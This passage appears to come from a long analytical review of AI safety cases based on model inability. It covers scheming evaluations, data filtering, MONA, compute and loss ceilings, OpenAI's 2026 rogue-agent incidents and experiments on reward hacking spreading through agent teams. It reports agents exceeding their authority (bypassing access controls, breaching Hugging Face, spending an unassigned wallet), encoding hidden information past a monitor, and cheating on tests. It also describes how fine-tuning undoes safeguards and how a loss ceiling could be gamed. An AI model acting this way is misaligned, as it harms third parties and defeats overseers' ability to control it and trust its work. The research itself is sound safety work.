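The "or" makes the rule more permissive than it first appears, because the case would still hold if a model passed all five stealth tests and eight of the eleven awareness tests. The 20% pass mark also makes the rule more permissive. A model that succeeded 19% of the time on every awareness test would pass none of them, yet would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That chance matters less if a schemer's first failure would expose it. Phuong and colleagues say the exact constants are inevitably somewhat arbitrary.

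Each model attempted most tests 50 times. Several models never succeeded at one stealth test, and the reported 95% interval for their success rates is 0 to 7.1%. The researchers searched for effective prompts only with the Gemini models and reused the best prompts on models from other companies, so they are less confident about those models.

They made the tests easier than real scheming, so that failing would be strong evidence of inability while passing would prove little. Testing the easiest cyberattacks follows the same logic. They also acknowledge that some human comparison groups had as few as five people, and that AI systems may differ from human employees in ways that make the required level of stealth wrong.

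### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praise the safety case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it. They judge it by the standard they would apply to a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research.

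The reviewers found the central claim too vague to assess. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case, so they supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had therefore not fully stated the class of goals, the environments or the resources that a competence limit would cover.

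Their most interesting objection is to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything.

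The examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. Both were accidents, whereas a saboteur would have to get a harmful change accepted on purpose. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But the person approving a change may not be able to tell a deliberate flaw from an honest mistake, so the CrowdStrike case makes it hard to argue that only someone in the top 5% for stealth could succeed.

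A short plan was also enough, because pushing one bad update has a goal depth close to one. It needs no new idea, only access to a system where a single change matters, so a limit on the length or originality of a model's plans would not have ruled it out.

The reviewers also checked the evidence for the claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people. They found a short paragraph of analogy, with no case studies or formal threat modelling. One of their three counter-arguments is that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, with the same fault in every copy, while the people overseeing them get tired or come to trust the systems too much.

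Barrett and colleagues judge that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment. They declined to turn these judgments into probabilities because the tests overlap and any numbers would be highly subjective. They also point out that the safety claim is about abilities inside the model, while the tests measure only behaviour, and they argue that black-box tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

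Another objection is that the case may not stay valid for long. It relies on the assistant lacking situational awareness, which developers are actively trying to improve because it makes an assistant more useful. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to list the observed behaviour that would invalidate it. They also argue that industries such as aviation never rely on product testing alone and also examine the organisation that built the product.

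DeepMind had a small part in the review. It clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Version 3.1 of its framework came out six days before the date on the review, so it can't be a reply to the published text, but it is relevant to the CrowdStrike objection. The framework's new level requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight, much less than the top human-level stealth in the original case. A model can therefore come under extra scrutiny well before it could deceive an expert. DeepMind still decides when a model has reached that level, partly by what it calls "subjective analysis".

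## Limits set before or during training

When a system fails a test, the testers learn that it can't do the task under their conditions, but usually not why, so they can't tell what would make it succeed. A limit is easier to trust if developers imposed it deliberately and know what it depends on. For instance, they might keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data or stop training before a model gets too good at predicting text.

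### Withholding knowledge

An AI system's ignorance protects people only if a harmful goal requires the missing information and the system can't obtain it some other way. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create this kind of ignorance by removing text relevant to biological weapons from a training set and training language models from scratch on the rest. They had in mind open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The developer of such a model can't monitor how people use it or recall the copies.

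Developers more often train a finished model not to use what it knows. Attackers can consistently undo this with at most a few hundred steps of further training (a step is one update to the parameters), probably because the knowledge is still in the network.

*Deep Ignorance* filters training data in two stages. The first uses key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms is kept without further checks, which covers about 92% of the main dataset. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and removes those it rates as hazardous, so a leaflet on hospital hygiene that mentions several pathogens might be kept. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

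O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter removed every document that the key terms caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main dataset and 9.36% of the documents for the final phase of training. Their weaker filter treated the main dataset the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

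They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, so filtering could lower the score by at most about 25 percentage points before it reached the level of guessing.

They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. That is a lot of text for an amateur to collect and use, but only about 0.05% of what the models originally trained on. An organisation able to train such a model could therefore continue the attack for much longer.

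The filter did not stop models from using the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did help in this case. It trains a network so that harmful subjects no longer produce its usual internal activity. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with documents supplied in the prompt.

A competence limit based on this filter would therefore have to exclude documents on the subject from the permitted resources. A company that runs a model on its own servers can try to enforce this exclusion by controlling search and inspecting prompts. Nobody can enforce it for an open-weight model, although open-weight models were the reason for the experiment. The filter still forces an attacker to find the right documents first, which should stop more beginners than specialists.

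Filtering the training data also doesn't remove planning ability. Hazardous biology is a narrow subject with its own vocabulary, so a list of terms can find most of it. But people write about planning everywhere, including in recipes, repair manuals, computer code and histories of wars, and a developer who removed all of that would have little left to train on. Serious harm also doesn't always require secret knowledge, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

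Stronger models might also work out missing facts from the facts they have. These experiments provide little evidence about that, because the models were small and the researchers did not try to match the best models of their size. An AI system has since disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which mathematicians had not done, so it is risky to assume that a frontier model can't reconstruct something specialists already know.

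### Shortening the horizon that training rewards

Instead of removing knowledge, a developer can change which plans training encourages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with the rewards that follow it:

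rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value. Training can therefore strengthen an action that seems pointless when the agent takes it, as long as it leads to reward later.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It sets γ to zero, so later rewards no longer count, and adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward:

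rᵢ (immediate) + rᵢ (approval)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, which may be a person, another model or a research project, must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future only in ways the overseer expects to work.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps, none of them enough alone, to earn a high reward for something its designers didn't want.

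#### Writing easy tests

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave programming problems written in ordinary language to a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote test cases, which are sample inputs with their expected outputs. It earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests.

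A model can exploit this by writing correct tests that all have the same answer, so that a program that always prints that answer will pass. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this. Its recorded reward went up, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA received less recorded reward but wrote much better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

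For example, suppose any valid set of tests earns 1, a program that passes them earns another 1, and the model's program passes varied tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. In ordinary training, varied tests lead to a total reward of 1.6 on average and trivial ones to 2, so the model is pushed towards trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 1 either way, and the reward for passing them affects only how the model writes programs.

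Because of the tie, this reward doesn't favour good tests either. The model may write them because it already tended to, or because an overseer gives them more approval. Farquhar and colleagues needed no extra supervision to prevent the hack here, but a model that started out writing trivial tests would presumably need some.

#### Hiding an applicant's nationality

The second experiment used simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. The model was supposed to rewrite each application without the nationality and then accept or reject it. A monitor checked the model's notes for references to nationality.

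Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its notes in a way the monitor missed, and used it to make more profitable decisions. The model did not learn to do this under MONA, because the accuracy of the final decision no longer affected the reward for the notes, so a hidden message in them earned no extra reward. This is encouraging for people who rely on reading a model's reasoning, because the method worked without a better monitor.

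Both experiments have only two steps. To test longer sequences, the researchers used a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice for the same task. MONA prevented this too. The agent learned better behavior when the overseer had better foresight, and even noisy foresight worked well. But when approval depended on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return despite the short horizon. A company that let its overseers check last week's results before grading similar actions might reintroduce the problem without noticing.

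#### Incentives and ability

MONA removes a training incentive for certain behaviour, but the model may still be capable of it. Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent could know how to carry out an undetectable hack. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore still learn to mislead the overseer in a single step. It may also have picked up a habit or aim elsewhere in training that leads it to scheme anyway.

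Someone with the weights could also retrain the model with ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA therefore can't support an inability argument. It supports the claim that the model is less likely to misuse its abilities, which is part of what Goemans and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument.

The short horizon doesn't limit the length of plans either. Approval serves the same function as the cost-to-goal term in Hassoon and Dredze's planner, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can still carry out a long plan if the overseer's estimates are good.

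MONA limits how far an agent's plans can depart from what its overseer understands. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would have rated that move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would not have learned to play it. The same training would also discourage a harmful plan that was equally surprising. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, and in January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks were still limited.

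The protection also depends on where a step ends. A step lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. A model that writes a thousand lines of code before running any of them has taken one step, and the overseer has to judge all thousand lines at once. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that very long single steps are very hard to evaluate.

### Restricting what developers can build with

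MONA helps only if developers choose to use it. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments should forbid some systems altogether. Their concern is "long-term planning agents", which are designed to prefer one plan over another when it is expected to serve a goal better over a long period. The category includes any agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run reward, and systems that imitate such agents, but not systems that only imitate people.

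This definition applies whether or not the finished network contains search. It would cover a bundle of heuristics that learned from long-run rewards, so it avoids the main weakness of a mechanism certificate.

The argument is that people can withhold reward from an agent, so an agent that maximizes future reward would do better if they couldn't. A sufficiently capable agent would therefore have a strong incentive to take away people's control over its reward if it got the chance. Testers would struggle to discover this safely, because an agent may behave well when it recognizes that a test gives it no real chance to escape control, and a test that does give it a real chance is dangerous.

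Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Since tests can't show which ones are safe, they want governments to strictly control the resources needed to build them, such as large amounts of computing power and powerful existing models.

The dilemma is convincing for an agent that can already recognize its tests. A developer might reply that every such agent was once weaker, and that frequent tests during training would reveal dangerous tendencies before it could hide them. This works only if the agent's abilities change little between tests. The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on the renamed planning tasks took less than four months, so the gaps between tests would have to be short.

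#### Objections to limits on computing power

A government that controls resources has to estimate how much to allow, which is difficult because a model's abilities are hard to predict from its scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a study of five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests, notes that researchers can predict how performance in pretraining improves with scale but have had much less success predicting particular abilities. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

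The research organisation Epoch AI makes a broader objection to rules based on computing power. Its *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that computing power is an increasingly unreliable proxy for what a model can do, partly because some uses of computation add more capability than others and partly because tools improve models after training. Epoch AI doesn't want to abandon these rules, which have advantages that many alternatives lack, but it thinks governments should review the measures periodically and add other kinds of evaluation.

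Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed larger pretraining runs would drive progress, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but it sped up again in 2026. Even so, a rule that counts only training computation misses whatever a model gains by reasoning for longer.

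Figures from Anthropic make the objection much stronger. In December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the disclosure, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for defining frontier models. These laws impose safety duties without banning any models, but a ban at that threshold would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

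Governments could lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has been asking for 10^25 operations since June 2026. Developers quickly learn to do as much with less compute, so a lower threshold would help only for a while. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan adds that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on a company's total computing power would therefore be harder to get round than a limit on each run. It would also be much less selective, slowing work on translation or weather forecasting as well as on planners.

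The exemption for systems that imitate people leaves another gap. It is reasonable if imitators stay close to human ability, but the chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues cite outplayed everyone it imitated. Most leading models are now also trained with reinforcement learning, so a regulator would have to decide how long a model's reward horizon must be for it to count as a long-term planner.

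### A ceiling on pretraining loss

A ceiling on how well a model predicts text would account for more efficient training, because it applies to the result of pretraining rather than the computation used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026).

Pretraining loss is the average penalty a model receives when it predicts text it hasn't seen. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

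loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore log-perplexity, and lower is better.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The losses start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

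Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If the recent rate continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, so a ceiling meant to precede those abilities would have to be set soon.

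Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that one condition for going further might be a successor to today's methods of monitoring written reasoning. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

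OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose: it reflects a broad range of abilities, doesn't reach a maximum score as ordinary tests do, and may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop before training a powerful predictor to act as an agent.

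#### Equal loss, unequal competence

Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises OpenAI for publishing its data and releases Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives these figures:

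| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so loss values are comparable only within a company. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A competence limit requires an upper bound on what a model can do, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates only the least it can do.

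Anthropic's newer models include a smaller reversal. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and an index of 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, predicted text slightly worse, with a loss of 0.243, but its index was higher, at 177.4.

Progress on long tasks also seems to have depended little on loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between them, had a time horizon more than 30 times as long as GPT-4's. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might have delayed very little of that progress.

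#### How much a ceiling would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a loss ceiling would leave untouched. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured how well their pretrained versions predicted recent text, and fitted a straight-line formula for their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

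score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c measures how much newer models improve without predicting text any better. It was 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' private models.

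The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also got similar results with code, web pages and miscellaneous text. This partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's complaint that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which appears more in recent models' training data.

Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the frontier. It may be too low under a ceiling, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move people and computing power to reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in about eight months at the same loss, or roughly 16 points a year, which is more than double Ivanov's figure. However, Anthropic's index may not use exactly the same scale, and those months included the first large gains from training models to reason.

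In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably help build still more capable ones while staying within the ceiling.

#### Making loss look worse

A developer could also keep a capable model within a ceiling by making it predict text badly in ways that hardly affect its abilities. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

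An auditor would notice that immediately, but a milder version is enough. Suppose a model gives one token in a thousand a probability of e^−50 when that token should be easy to predict. The average loss rises by 50/1,000, or 0.05, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model, at 0.732.

Developers might not have to cheat to get around a limit on loss. Kaplan lists ordinary technical choices that can raise loss without making the final model worse, such as changing how the learning rate falls near the end of training or giving the model other objectives besides predicting the next token. Customers don't choose a model for its loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making these choices. Larsen and colleagues suggest having auditors read the training code and briefly retrain a model to see whether its loss falls. They admit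 that it may be unclear which choices count as gaming.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when a ceiling ends. Researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and a company that broke the agreement could then apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour a ceiling, because even a temporary delay gives people time and the companies could improve the rule later. They would prefer one that also limits research into better pretraining.

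#### Whether more reinforcement learning is safer

Kaplan's third objection is that a ceiling would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic scored four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the reward for even one can teach a model to pursue high scores.

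Four models provide little evidence, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better partly because it showed the most awareness that it was being tested. The comparison varies the size of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it supports only half of Kaplan's argument. MONA's experiments support the other half by showing how ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flawed reward over several steps.

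Pachocki's side has a good answer about hidden reasoning. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and Kaplan accepts this. Written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so loss mostly tracks what the model can do before it writes anything down. A loss ceiling might therefore help limit planning that monitors can't see, though it does little to limit planning overall.

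That would be useful only if the written reasoning stays readable. OpenAI reported some decline in readability with GPT-6 Astra. Heavier reinforcement learning could make it worse, as it did when the loan-review model learned to hide nationalities in its notes. Kaplan replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch, and considers limiting pretraining alone riskier. Nobody has published a measurement showing which risk is greater.

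Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would count the gains from reinforcement learning, and a company could lower its score only by making its product worse or by lying. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models.

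But an index averages over many tests, so a ceiling on it would allow a model to be excellent at one harmful task and mediocre elsewhere. A model's score also depends on how well the testers run it. Better software alone greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3, and a similar improvement could raise a model's score above the ceiling after it had passed the check.

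## Incidents and team experiments compared with the limits

A limit on the horizon, novelty or range of a system's plans protects people only if dangerous behaviour requires plans that exceed it. The incidents OpenAI published in 2026 allow a rough check. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on the company's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In each, a model failed to follow instructions or did something its developers had not authorized and would not have wanted. Press accounts describe three cases from June and a larger breach that peaked in July in enough detail to compare them with the limits.

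### Four incidents

OpenAI's research team asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The agent tried several techniques to get the information and entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorization. It reached both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September.

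Another model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. The site blocked the model at first, but the model bypassed the access controls. The question of whether this was ethical appeared more than once in its written reasoning, but it continued. OpenAI rated the case critical.

On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a test task. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay. According to Forlini, the model reasoned that the wallet's details were public and the money was "effectively abandoned".

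The largest breach hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the activity leading up to it began in May, and that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face described "many thousands of individual actions" spread over many short-lived computing environments. The agents were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation. They used a previously unknown software flaw and exposed login details, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*.

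### How long, how new, and who set the goal

OpenAI doesn't classify its incidents by the length or novelty of the plan. The ratings below are an interpretation of the published accounts, and someone with the full logs might rate the incidents differently.

| Incident | Length | Familiarity | Assigned goal | Step nobody assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Several attempts; number of steps unknown | Unknown | Research public spending on medicine | Entering a restricted portal |
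| Hospital-bed data | Probably short | Probably familiar | A research task | Getting past access controls |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Short | Familiar | A test task | Spending someone else's money |
| Hugging Face | Thousands of actions over days, divided among agents | Mostly familiar, but with one flaw new to people | An evaluation task | Entering other companies' systems |

On this reading, harm is only loosely related to a plan's length and novelty. The longest and most original operation spread furthest, reaching several outside services as well as Hugging Face. But OpenAI rated the hospital-data case critical even though the plan seems to have been short and ordinary. Neither a limit on week-long plans nor one on plans unknown to specialists would have excluded that case or the wallet payment.

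Limiting a system to familiar goals would probably have helped even less. In all four cases, people had assigned the overall goal, and the trouble came from a step the agent took to reach it. In comments the Science Media Centre collected on the Hugging Face breach, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because the agent had no motive of its own and was doing what people had asked.

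The forbidden step may not have been new to the models either. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks earlier training runs may have rewarded cheating and hacking, because an automated grader that misses a cheat still gives the reward. Forlini reports that the grader in the hospital-data case marked some of the responses correct. This kind of training could lead a model to get round blocks out of habit, without comparing plans.

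Four cases can't establish a correlation. OpenAI chose what to publish from what it had noticed. Nobody has published how many long or original plans OpenAI's agents completed harmlessly, so we can't calculate how often such plans cause harm. The accounts also don't include how long a skilled person would have needed, how many attempts failed, or how much of the Hugging Face operation any one agent carried out.

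The public record also has larger gaps. In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Greg Casar complains that the company acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but would not describe it or say how much there was. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a public German wiki, an episode the company had apparently decided not to disclose.

Some evidence suggests that the length of a run matters for a reason other than planning ability. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. So an agent that takes only short, familiar steps may become more dangerous after several hours, once it has lost track of a restriction. A developer could limit how long agents work before someone reviews them, which is much easier than limiting the plans they can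 find.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face breach involved many agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board on 27 June, but that staff let the evaluation continue. A limit measured on one agent would be of little use if agents behaved differently in groups.

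*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Most agents received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

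When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of each member's previous submission. An automatic check had labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The file could influence agents by showing them how to cheat or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. The second effect seems to have been stronger. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, but gave them no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. In a team with an empty file and no such statement, 4 of 68 did. Showing lone agents a working cheat from an unnamed source had a smaller effect, raising cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

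Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they arrived before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

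Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and labelled nothing as accepted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because both cheating and cheating neighbours became more common over time. The experiments that changed only the shared file do support a causal effect. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat doesn't always spread.

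The models also differed. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks cheating was probably not too difficult for the model.

### Teams that check less

A group can also do worse without any member breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams made up of a manager that divided up the work and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

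No program could meet both goals in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. To catch 95% of them, it would have to treat at least 27 patients, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445.

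Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. The gap didn't grow consistently with ability, though. On a task to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

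Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders with one part to write were less likely to test the whole program, and when they saw it failing patients, they were more likely to treat this as someone else's problem. When a statistical analysis compared runs in which agents had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it to similar degrees, the average advantage of working alone fell from 24 points to 4. But another model judged these behaviours from transcripts after being told each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

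The changes to the teams are stronger evidence because the researchers made them deliberately. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification as well raised it by 32 points. Group chats and ordinary peer review did not reliably help. The tests covered only Claude models, so teams of other models might respond differently.

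### Whether limiting each agent limits the group

Neither experiment shows a group doing something its members could not do. Vaid's lone agents could already cheat, and did when one sentence made it seem acceptable. The sepsis teams could have built a more cautious program. Only the way the agents used their abilities changed, so a developer would be wrong to treat the 7% cheating rate as a limit on competence. To test competence, Vaid would have had to ask lone agents to pass the faulty test by any means.

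The experiments show that a low rate of misbehaviour in one agent is poor evidence about a team. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite two earlier findings on a separate question, whether agents are more capable together than alone. Attackers combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could reliably complete alone, and teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

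A team of agents could succeed at an attack far more often than any of its members could alone. Suppose an attack has four stages, and four agents each succeed at a different stage 90% of the time and at the others 5% of the time. Working alone, each agent would complete the whole attack about once in 8,900 attempts. If each does the stage it is good at, and handing over the work causes no errors, the team succeeds 66% of the time. An evaluator could truthfully certify that every agent's success rate on the whole attack is below 0.1%, but this would give no useful protection against the team.

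A team of identical agents can make many attempts at once, which has much the same effect as one agent trying repeatedly, but the team has no specialities to combine.

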